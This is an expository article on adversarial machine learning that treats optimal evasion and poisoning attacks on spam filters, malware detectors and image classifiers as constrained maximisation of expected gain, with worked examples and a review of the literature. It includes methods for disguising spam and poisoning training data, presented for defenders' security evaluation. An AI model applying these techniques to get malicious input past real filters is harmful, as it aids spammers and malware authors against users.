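# Optimal attacks on learning systems as constrained maximisation of expected gain

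## Learning systems and the attacks made on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The attacker is someone who gains from a wrong answer, such as a spammer whose messages a filter ought to catch, or someone whose malicious program a detector ought to stop. Few attackers can get inside the system, but most can choose some of the data it receives. Their mathematical problem is to find the manipulation within their power that gains them the most on average, given what they do not know about the target. Researchers call a solution an optimal attack. Defenders also compute such attacks to find out how badly their own systems can fail.

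### How a learned filter decides

An email filter needs each message converted into numbers, called features. The simplest scheme has one feature for each word in a fixed vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The email becomes a vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, which is often very long. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drew almost 290,000 such features from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

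A classifier maps the vector to a score $s(x)$ and compares the score with a threshold. Here a higher score always means "more likely malicious", so the filter blocks a message whose score exceeds the threshold. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum:

$$s(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$$

Suppose "cheap" has weight 2, "watch" 1 and "meeting" −1.5, and the threshold is 2. An email with "cheap" and "watch" scores 3, and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.5, and the same sales pitch gets through. Naive Bayes, the standard spam classifier of the early 2000s, calculates its weights from word counts. Each word that occurs in the message contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail.

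The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets in. A lower threshold stops more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Most users mind losing a message far more than seeing a stray advertisement, so the spam experiments in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) penalised a false positive 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as a false negative. SpamBayes, a filter used as a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure".

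The weights come from training. The designer collects examples $(x_i,y_i)$, where the label $y_i$ records whether message $i$ was spam, and picks a loss function $\ell$ that puts a number on the error of each prediction. The squared difference between prediction and label is a common choice. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the general form of the training problem, which for a classifier with weights $w$ reads

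$$w^\star=\arg\min_{w}\ \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,s_w(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\rho(w).$$

The sum measures how badly the weights fit the training data. The term $\rho(w)$ grows with the complexity of the classifier, and $\lambda$ sets how much that complexity counts. Without this term, a flexible classifier could memorise its examples and fail on new mail. Support vector machines and neural networks, both frequent targets in research on attacks, fit the same pattern. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, and a kernel lets that boundary curve. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple functions.

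Training software often solves the minimisation by following a gradient. The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives, one per variable, and it points in the direction the function rises fastest. Moving the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss makes the filter fit its examples slightly better. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and move the message's features a small step against the gradient of $s$, which makes the message look slightly more legitimate. In a linear classifier that gradient is the weight vector $w$, so the words with the largest weights are the most worth changing.

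Attackers usually have to keep the change small, and "small" needs a definition. If $\delta=x'-x$ is the difference between the manipulated and the original input, three measures, or norms, are in common use:

- the largest change to any one feature, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$;
- the total change, $\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$;
- the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.

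If a spammer adds four words, the total change is 4, the Euclidean length of the change is 2, and the largest change to any one feature is 1. The largest change would still be 1 after a thousand added words, so it is a poor limit for word features. It works well for images, because pixel values are graded. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that limiting the largest change or the Euclidean length produces faint changes to all the pixels, while limiting the total change produces strong changes to a few.

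Expected value accounts for the attacker's uncertainty by averaging a quantity's possible values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a spammer gains 20 units when a message gets through and loses 1 unit for every added word, as in one of Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. If adding five words gives the message a 0.5 chance of getting through, the expected gain is $0.5\times20-5=5$. If adding ten words raises the chance to 0.9, the expected gain is $0.9\times20-10=8$, so the second option is better. The spammer can make this comparison without knowing the filter, as long as he can assign probabilities to its behaviour.

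### Ways of attacking it

Evasion happens at test time, when the attacker changes a message so that the trained filter misclassifies it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of spelling "cheap" as "che4p". The filter has a high weight for "cheap" but none for a word that was not in its training data.

Poisoning happens earlier, through the training data. Many filters retrain regularly on the mail they receive, and anyone can send mail. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to advertise with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two lines apart because they contain the same words. If it learns the harmless version as legitimate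 mail, it may later let the advertisement in. For this to work, the filter must retrain before the campaign starts, and a word such as "Viagra" may be too strong a sign of spam to disguise this way. Much of the older literature calls poisoning attacks causative and evasion attacks exploratory.

The damage can take several forms. An integrity violation gets malicious input past the system, as in both of these examples. An availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, mostly through false positives. Huang and colleagues did this to SpamBayes by poisoning its training data with messages that contained a whole dictionary. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, it gave every word in the dictionary a higher spam score and began to treat ordinary mail as suspicious. A spammer might want this because a user whose filter blocks real mail will probably switch it off.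 A dishonest merchant might want a competitor to miss orders. Availability attacks that do not alter the training data are uncommon, and Barreno and colleagues suspect that attackers who cannot influence training have easier ways to disrupt a service.

In a privacy violation, an attacker extracts confidential information about the training data or the users. Biggio and colleagues outline such an attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker submits files that have features typical of a particular author, observes how the detector classifies them, and may learn something about that author's files in the training set.

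Attackers also differ in how broadly they aim. A targeted attack concerns one message or one victim, while an indiscriminate attack seeks any success across a broad class, with a continuous range in between. Some papers instead use "targeted" for an attack that forces one chosen wrong label, such as making a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Biggio and Roli call that attack error-specific, and call an attack error-generic when any wrong label will do. The distinction does not apply to a filter with only two labels, because each message has only one possible wrong label.

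Biggio and Roli use the symbol $\theta$ for everything an attacker could know about a target, namely the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the loss it minimises, and the learned weights. A white-box attacker knows all of $\theta$. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or the weights, and can gather similar mail to train a stand-in filter. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and observe the answers. Biggio and Roli insist that even this attacker knows something. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for, and must at least find out what kind of features it uses, since adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that monitors programs as they run.

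### Why defenders compute attacks

A designer normally tests a filter by cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into parts, trains the filter on all but one, counts the errors on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The error rate holds for future mail only if that mail follows the same distribution as the collected data, an assumption called stationarity. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that an intelligent adversary violates this assumption, and that the designer can hardly predict how the data will change.

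Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the mildest of the three penalties, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked 2 of the legitimate ones. A simulated spammer who knew the filter completely then added up to 20 words to each spam message. The filter missed all 481 but still blocked only 2 legitimate messages, so the attack could not be detected from its errors on legitimate mail. Few real spammers know a filter that well, so this result is best read as a worst case.

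Defenders have often responded to attacks only after seeing them, as happened repeatedly with image spam in the mid-2000s. Spammers moved their text into attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders recovered the text with character-recognition software and blocked known pictures by their signatures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, which defeated both measures, and researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam has since declined, but Biggio and colleagues consider the cause debatable, since the pictures also required more time and bandwidth from spammers.

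A race between a spammer and a filter may not settle. When Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer and filter take turns adapting, the filter's results swung between two levels. The spammer added innocent words to disguise its messages, and the retrained filter then treated those words as signs of spam. The spammer dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again.

Designers can instead simulate attacks before deployment. The designer identifies plausible attackers, computes their best attacks, measures how far performance falls as the attacker's budget grows, strengthens the filter where the loss is too great, and repeats the process. This proactive approach fits the principle of security by design, under which a system should not depend on secrets that may leak. Testers therefore often give the simulated attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. The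 simulation covers only the attackers the designer has thought of, and Biggio and colleagues claim the modest benefit that real attackers need more time, skill and resources to find the next weakness.

A weak simulated attack can also make a detector look more secure than it is. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion they could conceive. Against a nonlinear support vector machine it succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity itself made the detector robust. Biggio and Roli, who recount the episode, argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. An attack that followed the gradient of the nonlinear score succeeded, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

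### From spam filters to deep networks

Work on computing the attacker's best move goes back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own utilities and costs. Their spammer maximises expected utility, and an algorithm finds the lowest-cost disguise for each message, which the filter can then take into account. In the experiment with added words, a filter that did so missed 93 of the 481 disguised messages, about as many as the plain filter had missed with no adversary. This result depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's parameters and that the spammer behaves exactly as the filter's designer expects.

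Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge. In their 2005 work, the spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer needs just one low-cost message that passes, so does not try to reconstruct the whole filter. They tried the method on two filters trained on the Hotmail data. Some runs never found a starting point (16% for one filter, 28% for the other). Of the rest, more than half ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. The median number of test messages ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list.

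*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by their influence on training, the security violation they cause and how specific they are. It did not include privacy, which Huang and colleagues added in their own classification five years later.

Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari in Italy then turned the taxonomy into a procedure. The designer writes the adversary's goal as a function to optimise, states what the adversary knows and can manipulate, and derives the optimal attack from those assumptions. In 2013 the group published a gradient attack on nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. In one test, attacks computed on a stand-in classifier also worked, with high probability, on the real one.

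Deep networks entered the field through an attempt to understand what they had learned. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label an image-recognition network predicted. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. The altered pictures, called adversarial examples, drew great interest. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from this discovery and rediscover older results, including stand-in models and iterative gradient attacks. They are defending their own priority, but the spam papers of 2004 and 2005 show that the field began earlier.

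The two lines of work also posed different problems. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the classifier mislabel it. The Cagliari group set a maximum distance from the original and looked for the input within it that the classifier gets wrong with the greatest confidence. Biggio and Roli regard the smallest change as a good measure of a classifier's sensitivity but a poor model of an attacker. A spammer who may add twenty words has little reason to stop at the first version that scores below the threshold, because a slightly stricter threshold would catch it.

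## The optimisation problem and its parts

The Cagliari group stated the attacker's problem in its most general form in a paper on clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. Analysts cluster malicious programs to find families of related ones, and they often collect the programs from public sources to which an attacker can also contribute. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, define the optimal attack as a solution of

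$$\max_{A'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[g(A';\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad A'\in\Omega(A).$$

Nothing in the formula is specific to clustering. It fits an attack on a spam filter just as well.

### What each symbol stands for

$A$ is the set of initial attack samples, such as spam messages in their original wording, and $A'$ is the manipulated version that the attacker sends. $A$ can be empty, because an attacker who only wants to spoil a training set has no message to preserve and can make up the data from scratch.

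The feasible domain $\Omega(A)$ contains every $A'$ that the attacker can produce from $A$. When the attacker poisons a clustering algorithm, it contains every set of at most $m$ points whose feature values lie between fixed limits, where $m$ is the budget. The solution is then a set of feature vectors, and the attacker still has to build programs that have those features. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) use the same formula in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*. They warn that building such programs can be difficult and suggest writing suitable restrictions into $\Omega$ from the start.

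The target parameters $\theta$ describe the system under attack. The attack objective $g(A';\theta)$ measures numerically how well $A'$ serves the attacker if the target is $\theta$. It could be 1 if a spam message gets through and 0 otherwise, or the amount by which poisoned data change the clusters. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues credit Laskov and Kloft with the idea of stating the attacker's goal as a function to maximise.

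The attacker's belief $\mu$ is a probability distribution over $\theta$. If the attacker considers $K$ targets possible, the expectation is a weighted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[g(A';\theta)\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(\theta_k)\,g(A';\theta_k)$$

The optimal attack is the manipulation $A'$ with the highest expected gain. The attacker must choose $A'$ before learning the true value of $\theta$, so the choice cannot depend on $\theta$.

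With perfect knowledge, $\mu$ puts all its probability on the true parameters $\theta_0$. Mathematicians call this a point mass or Dirac measure. The sum then has one term, and the problem reduces to maximising $g(A';\theta_0)$. For other cases, Biggio and colleagues use the entropy of $\mu$ to indicate how uncertain the attacker is. With finitely many candidates it is

$$H(\mu)=-\sum_{k}\mu(\theta_k)\log_2\mu(\theta_k),$$

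which is 0 bits for a point mass and $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ equally likely targets.

### An example with two candidate models

A small example shows how the parts interact. The example and the proofs below apply ordinary decision theory to the 2013 formula and do not come from the attack papers.

An attacker has an input with two features, $x=(1,1)$, and knows that the target is one of two linear classifiers. Model 1 has weights $(1,0)$ and Model 2 has weights $(0,1)$, so each uses only one feature. The attacker assigns probability 0.6 to Model 1 and 0.4 to Model 2. The input scores 1 under both models and evades detection if its score under the target becomes negative. The attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 1.1.

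Attacking the average model fails whichever model is real, because both scores stay positive. The average model's weights are $0.6\times(1,0)+0.4\times(0,1)=(0.6,0.4)$. Moving the full distance of 1.1 directly against these weights lowers the first feature by about 0.92 and the second by about 0.61, so the score falls to about 0.08 under Model 1 and 0.39 under Model 2.

Spending the whole budget on the first feature gives scores of −0.1 and 1. This attack evades Model 1 but not Model 2, so it succeeds with probability 0.6. No attack within the budget does better, because evading both models would require lowering both features by more than 1, a distance of more than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. An attacker who knew the model could always succeed by spending the whole budget on the right feature.

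If the budget rises to 1.5, the attacker can lower both features by about 1.06 and evade both models, so knowing which one is real no longer helps. Even with this budget, the attack on the average model evades only Model 1, because it gives scores of about −0.25 on Model 1 and 0.17 on Model 2.

| Budget | Success of the attack on the average model | Best possible success without knowing the model | Success if the model is known |
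|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### When the average model is enough

The attack on the average model is optimal for a different objective. Suppose the attacker wants the lowest expected score, so that $g(x';w)=-w\cdot x'$, where $w$ is the unknown weight vector. For any fixed $x'$ this is linear in $w$, and the expectation of a linear function is the function of the expectation:

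$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu}[-w\cdot x']=-\bar w\cdot x',\qquad \bar w=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu}[w].$$

Two attackers with different beliefs but the same mean weights $\bar w$ have the same optimal attack. With a Euclidean budget $B$, that attack is $\delta=-B\,\bar w/\|\bar w\|_2$, which lowers the average score by $B\|\bar w\|_2$, the most the budget allows.

In the example, this attack lowers the average score to 0.21, compared with 0.34 when the entire budget goes to the first feature, but it does worse on success.

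If $g$ is 1 for evasion and 0 for detection, its expectation is the probability that the real model gives $x'$ a negative score, and the mean of $\theta$ does not determine that probability. For example, an attacker who is certain that the weights are $(0.6,0.4)$ has a belief with the same mean as the original one. With a budget of 1.1, however, this attacker cannot lower the score below 0.21, so the best success probability is 0 instead of 0.6. The attacker with two candidate models does better because some of the possible models are easy to evade, which the mean does not show. A success-or-failure objective thus requires the whole distribution, or at least the probability of every group of models that a single feasible input can evade.

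The choice between score and success matters much less when the attacker has perfect knowledge. If any feasible input evades a known classifier, the input with the lowest score evades it too. An attacker who is certain of $\theta$ can replace $g$ with any strictly increasing function of $g$ without changing the best attack. Under uncertainty, the size of each gain matters as well as its rank, because a gain against one possible target can offset a loss against another in the expectation.

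Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, found the same weakness in real classifiers. They trained five linear support vector machines to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different random quarter of the pixels. All five were more than 97% accurate. Attacking the classifier with the averaged weights lowered their mean accuracy to 31.4%, while the best single change for each image, with the same budget, lowered it to 12%. Perdomo and Singer explain that a classifier the attack has already fooled still contributes its weights to the average, so the attack keeps using budget on it. The averaged classifier can also fail because a few scores are very wrong while other members are still right. At a budget of 1.5 in the two-model example, the average score is −0.08, but Model 2 still detects the input.

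A success-or-failure objective can depend on the mean of an uncertain probability. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (2018) describes an attacker who is unsure of the probability $p$ that the classifier will label a manipulated message malicious. The attacker has a distribution over $p$ for each manipulation, but only its mean affects the expected utility, which is linear in $p$. This mean has to come from averaging the classifier's decisions, not from the decision of an average classifier.

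### Versions that fix θ

The 2013 and 2014 papers on clustering both include the expectation in the general formula. But they assume perfect knowledge before deriving any particular attack, so the expectation drops out and never has to be calculated.

Later versions leave it out altogether. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, cite the 2013 approach but maximise $g(A';\theta)$ for one given $\theta$. An attacker who lacks the target's training data collects similar data, puts them into $\theta$ in place of the real ones, and solves the same problem. The survey by Biggio and Roli does the same for classifiers:

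$$A^\star\in\arg\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)} g(A';\theta).$$

Both works describe gray-box and black-box attackers by replacing the unknown components of $\theta$ with guesses. In them, $\theta$ stands for what the attacker knows, whereas in 2013 it stood for the target and $\mu$ for the knowledge. One could still define $g$ as an average over everything the attacker does not know, but in each of the survey's limited-knowledge cases the attacker treats a single guess $\hat\theta$ as certain, which is equivalent to setting $\mu$ to a point mass on $\hat\theta$.

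Fixing $\theta$ makes the problem much easier to solve, since the attacker needs only one stand-in model, but the attacker can no longer hedge against other possible models. Suppose the budget is 1.5 and the stand-in matches Model 1. Using the whole budget on the first feature minimises the stand-in's score, giving −0.5 under Model 1 but leaving the score under Model 2 at 1. This attack succeeds with probability 0.6, although an equal change to both features would always succeed. The spare budget only widens the margin by which the attack evades Model 1, which does not make success more likely.

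This matters when a designer uses stand-in models to test a system. The test fairly measures how well an attack computed for $\hat\theta$ works against the true $\theta_0$, but if that attack fails, an equally ignorant attacker who hedged might still succeed.

Some attack formulas contain an expectation that does not represent the attacker's uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, study models that have a probability distribution over their own weights and average their predictions over it. In one attack, the attacker minimises $(\bar f(x')-t)^2$ to bring the average prediction $\bar f(x')$ as close as possible to a chosen value $t$. A white-box attacker knows this distribution, so $\mu$ is a point mass, and the expectation comes only from how the target makes predictions.

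The problem changes if the system uses one set of weights $w$ drawn from that distribution and the attacker does not know which. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w(x')-t)^2\big]=(\bar f(x')-t)^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(f_w(x')\big).$$

The extra term is the variance of the predictions across the possible weights. An uncertain attacker, unlike the attacker in the white-box problem, therefore has a reason to avoid inputs on which the possible models disagree.

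### What knowing the target is worth

The value of perfect information is the average amount the attacker would gain by learning $\theta$ before choosing the attack:

$$\mathrm{VPI}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{A'}g(A';\theta)\Big]-\max_{A'}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[g(A';\theta)\big],$$

where both maxima are over $\Omega(A)$. In the first term the attacker chooses a separate $A'$ for each target. In the second, one $A'$ has to serve for all. The value is $1-0.6=0.4$ at a budget of 1.1 and $1-1=0$ at a budget of 1.5.

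The value of knowing the target is never negative. Against each target $\theta$, any attack $A'$ gains at most what the best attack on that target gains. Averaging over $\theta$ preserves the inequality, so the expected gain of $A'$ is at most the first term. This includes the attack that achieves the second term, so the second term cannot exceed the first. The value is zero exactly when a single attack is best against every target with nonzero probability. At a budget of 1.5, the equal change to both features is such an attack. At a budget of 0.9, every attack fails, so all attacks are equally good and the value is again zero.

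Entropy alone does not measure how much uncertainty hurts the attacker. The belief in the example has an entropy of 0.97 bits at every budget, yet the loss it causes the attacker goes from 0 to 0.4 and back to 0 as the budget grows. A more uncertain attacker may even do better. For example, an attacker might face ten equally likely classifiers that all have weights $(1,0)$ but each flag an input when its score reaches a different threshold between −0.09 and 0. The entropy is 3.3 bits, but an attacker with a budget of 1.1 can evade all ten without knowing the threshold, by using it all to change the first feature. Biggio and colleagues claim only that entropy indicates the level of uncertainty, which is correct.

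Researchers on quantitative information flow, who measure how much secret information a system leaks, work with the same quantities. In *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)* (2017), an adversary makes a guess $w$ about a secret $x$ and gains $g(w,x)$. The vulnerability of the secret is the highest expected gain of any guess:

$$V_g(\pi)=\max_{w}\sum_x\pi(x)\,g(w,x).$$

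If the guess is the manipulated data and the secret is $\theta$, this is the 2013 attack problem with finitely many targets. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines leakage as the increase in the attacker's maximum expected gain from observing the system's output. When this increase is expressed as a difference, leakage measures how much the attacker gains from the observation.

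Entropy does measure the handicap of one particular adversary, whose task differs from a spammer's. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) explains that Shannon entropy corresponds to an adversary who tries to guess the true probability distribution. This adversary states a probability for each possible secret and loses $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the true one. Without further information, the smallest expected loss is the entropy, $H(\mu)$. An adversary who knew the secret would give it probability 1 and lose nothing, so the value of perfect information is exactly $H(\mu)$.

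Partial information cannot hurt the attacker on average either, provided that the observation is free and does not alert the defender. For a fixed $A'$, the expected gain is linear in the probabilities that make up the attacker's belief $\mu$. The best expected gain is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is a convex function of $\mu$. An observation gives the attacker one of several new beliefs, whose average, weighted by how likely each is, equals the old belief. By convexity, the average of the best gains under the new beliefs is at least the best gain under the old one.

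Information has value to the attacker only if it can change the attack. Suppose that, at a budget of 1.1, the attacker receives a clue that points to the right model 80% of the time, whichever model is real. Following the clue succeeds with probability 0.8, so the clue is worth 0.2, half as much as full knowledge. A clue that is right only 55% of the time reduces the average entropy but is worth nothing. Model 1 remains more likely even when the clue points to Model 2, so the attack stays the same.

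### Expectation against worst case

Choosing the manipulation at random cannot increase the attacker's expected gain under a fixed belief. If the attacker draws $A'$ from a distribution $q$, the expected gain is the $q$-weighted average of the expected gains of the individual attacks, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for an attacker choosing which of several system configurations to attack. The optimal strategy is to attack the one with the highest expected utility with probability 1. The paper nevertheless recommends a strategy that mostly does this but sometimes picks at random. Picking at random lowers the expected gain under the belief whenever the options differ in value, so it can help only if the belief is wrong or the defender reacts.

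An optimal attack may look random to a defender who does not know what the attacker wants or believes. In the 2018 adversarial risk analysis paper, the defender repeatedly samples utilities and beliefs the attacker might have and computes the best attack for each sample. This produces a distribution over attacks, even though each simulated attacker chooses only one.

Randomising can help an attacker who wants a guarantee. The worst-case criterion, in its randomised form, asks for the best expected gain that the attacker can be sure of whichever candidate is real:

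$$\max_{q}\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A'\sim q}\big[g(A';\theta)\big].$$

At a budget of 1.1, every fixed attack fails against at least one model, so its guaranteed success probability is 0. If the attacker tosses a fair coin to decide which feature to change, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 against either model. No randomised attack can guarantee more, because each fixed attack evades at most one model. The success probabilities against the two models therefore add up to at most 1, and the lower one is at most 0.5. Under the original belief, the coin toss succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the best fixed attack, so the attacker gives up 0.1 in success probability to get the guarantee.

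Perdomo and Singer adopt this criterion for a defender who chooses among several classifiers, all known to the attacker. They treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the classifiers and finds the best fixed attack against that mixture. It then lowers the weight of every classifier the attack fooled, and repeats. The final attack is a random choice among all the attacks found. Each round is an ordinary expected-gain problem in which the weights serve as $\mu$. In the two-model example, the attack found in each round would keep switching between the two features, and the final attack would be close to the fair coin.

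On the digit images, the best fixed attack reduced the five classifiers' mean accuracy to 12%, but the classifier that resisted best on each image was still right 30% of the time. The randomised attack left a slightly higher mean accuracy, 13.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the best-resisting classifier to 16.8%. The theory predicts that randomising makes the attack slightly less effective on average but gives it a better guarantee.

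On five image-recognition networks, however, the randomised attack improved both the mean, from 16.2% to 15.1%, and the figure for the most resistant network, from 36% to 24.2%. Randomising cannot improve the mean if the fixed attack is optimal, so the fixed attack must have been suboptimal. This is unsurprising, since Perdomo and Singer could only approximate the optimal fixed attack for neural networks.

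A worst-case attack need not be random if some feasible input evades every candidate. In *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), an attack that gave four digit classifiers equal weight fooled all four at once in 48.17% of cases. An attack that shifted weight towards the hardest classifiers did so in 90.16%. Its average success was also higher, because it gained much more on the two harder classifiers than it lost on the two easier ones. The equal-weight attack evidently did not maximise average success, probably because it averaged a smooth measure of error instead of success itself.

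Which criterion suits an attacker depends on where the probabilities come from. A spammer who sends one message to a million filters, 60% of them like Model 1, can expect 600,000 to let it through, and has no reason to accept 500,000 for the sake of a guarantee. An attacker who has merely guessed the 0.6 takes a larger risk, because if the true figure is 0.3, the fixed attack succeeds 30% of the time, while the coin toss still succeeds half the time. The coin toss also makes sense against a defender who can learn the attacker's habits and choose a model in response.

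The worst-case criterion does not require probabilities, but it depends heavily on which targets the attacker considers possible. If we add a third classifier, with probability 0.001, that no feasible input can evade, every attack has a guaranteed success of 0, so the criterion ranks good and useless attacks equally. The best expected success falls only from 0.6 to 0.5994.

### When an optimal attack exists

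The formula requires that a best attack exists. One always exists if the feasible domain is finite, as when a spammer may add up to twenty words from a fixed vocabulary. For continuous features, a best attack exists if $\Omega(A)$ is non-empty, closed and bounded, and $g$ is bounded and continuous in $A'$ for every $\theta$. The expected gain is then also continuous, so it reaches a maximum on $\Omega(A)$. Without a budget there may be no maximum, because an attacker can keep lowering a linear score indefinitely.

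A success-or-failure objective jumps at the threshold, so this argument does not cover it. Perdomo and Singer give an argument that does, for finitely many classifiers. With $n$ classifiers and $k$ labels there are at most $k^n$ combinations of predictions, and the expected gain depends only on which combination the input produces. The expected gain can therefore take only finitely many values, so there is a largest value among those the attacker can reach. The best attack need not be unique. For example, at a budget of 1.1, any feasible change that lowers the first feature by more than 1 succeeds with probability 0.6.

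The maximum can disappear when each change also reduces the attacker's gain. Suppose the target is certainly Model 1, evasion is worth 1, and each unit of change reduces the gain by 0.2. The attacker must lower the first feature by more than 1, because a score of exactly 0 does not evade. A change of 1.01 yields 0.798 and a change of 1.001 yields 0.7998. The gain can get arbitrarily close to 0.8 but never reach it, so for every successful attack there is a slightly better one. In practice, an attacker can stop at a change just above 1, and if the feature can take only finitely many values, as a pixel can, one of the successful changes gives the largest gain.

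## What the attacker is assumed to want

The objective $g$ determines which feasible manipulation is best. A spammer who wants one message delivered and a merchant who wants a competitor to miss orders could attack the same filter with the same budget, but they would send it different data. Researchers mostly use a few standard objectives, partly because attackers plausibly have these goals and partly because a computer can maximise them.

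### Objectives in common use

Against a filter with two labels, the usual objective is the lowest score on a malicious input, $g(x';\theta)=-s(x')$. A classifier with more labels computes a score $z_k(x')$ for each label $k$ and predicts the label with the highest one. In a neural network, researchers call these raw scores logits. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, Biggio and Roli use the margin between the best wrong label and the true label $y$:

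$$g(x';\theta)=\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x')-z_y(x').$$

The margin is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right. An attacker who needs one particular label $t$ maximises $z_t(x')-\max_{k\neq t}z_k(x')$ instead. Suppose a picture of a stop sign scores 5 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". An attacker who wants any error starts 1 point short and will probably push the picture towards "yield", while one who needs "speed limit" starts 4 points short.

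Other attacks maximise the network's confidence in the chosen label. The network converts its logits into probabilities by the softmax formula,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the attacker maximises $p_t$. This can fall short of the goal, because $p_t$ may rise while another label stays ahead of it.

In poisoning, the attacker cares about the model that results from training. The usual objective is the loss $L$ of that model on a validation set, which is a set of clean examples that the attacker holds as a sample of future inputs:

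$$g(A';\theta)=L\big(D_{\text{val}},w^\star(A')\big),$$

where $w^\star(A')$ are the weights that the target learns from its own data plus $A'$. An attacker who wants specific mistakes relabels the validation examples as he would like the model to label them, and minimises the loss on those labels. Either way, each candidate $A'$ leads to a different trained model, which makes the objective expensive to compute.

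Clustering has no correct labels, so the attacker compares the clusters before and after the attack. Let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if original point $i$ belongs to cluster $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y'$ describe the same points after the attack. The entry of $YY^\top$ for points $i$ and $j$ is 1 if they share a cluster, so

$$g(A';\theta)=\big\|YY^\top-Y'Y'^\top\big\|_F$$

grows with the number of pairs that the attack joins or separates. (The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries.) If an attack merges two clusters of two points each, it joins four pairs. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the distance is $\sqrt8\approx2.83$. Comparing pairs avoids having to match up cluster names, which are arbitrary.

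### The cheapest disguise

Lowd and Meek set no budget. Their attacker looks for the cheapest input that the classifier labels harmless:

$$\min_{x'}\ a(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x')\le T,\qquad a(x')=\sum_i a_i\,|x'_i-x_i|.$$

Here $T$ is the filter's threshold and $x$ is the email that makes the best sales pitch. The coefficient $a_i$ is how much each unit of change in feature $i$ damages the pitch. Removing the product's name would damage it more than removing most other words.

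If the features are continuous and the classifier is linear, the best attack changes only one feature. Lowering the score by $G$ through feature $i$ costs $a_iG/|w_i|$, so the attacker picks the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost. For example, a feature with weight 2 and cost 4 lowers the score by 3 at a cost of 6, while one with weight 1 and cost 1 does so at a cost of 3. An attacker who does not know the weights can estimate their ratios by starting from a message near the threshold and testing how far each feature must move before the label flips. Lowd and Meek prove that a polynomial number of such queries brings the cost as close to the minimum as the attacker likes.

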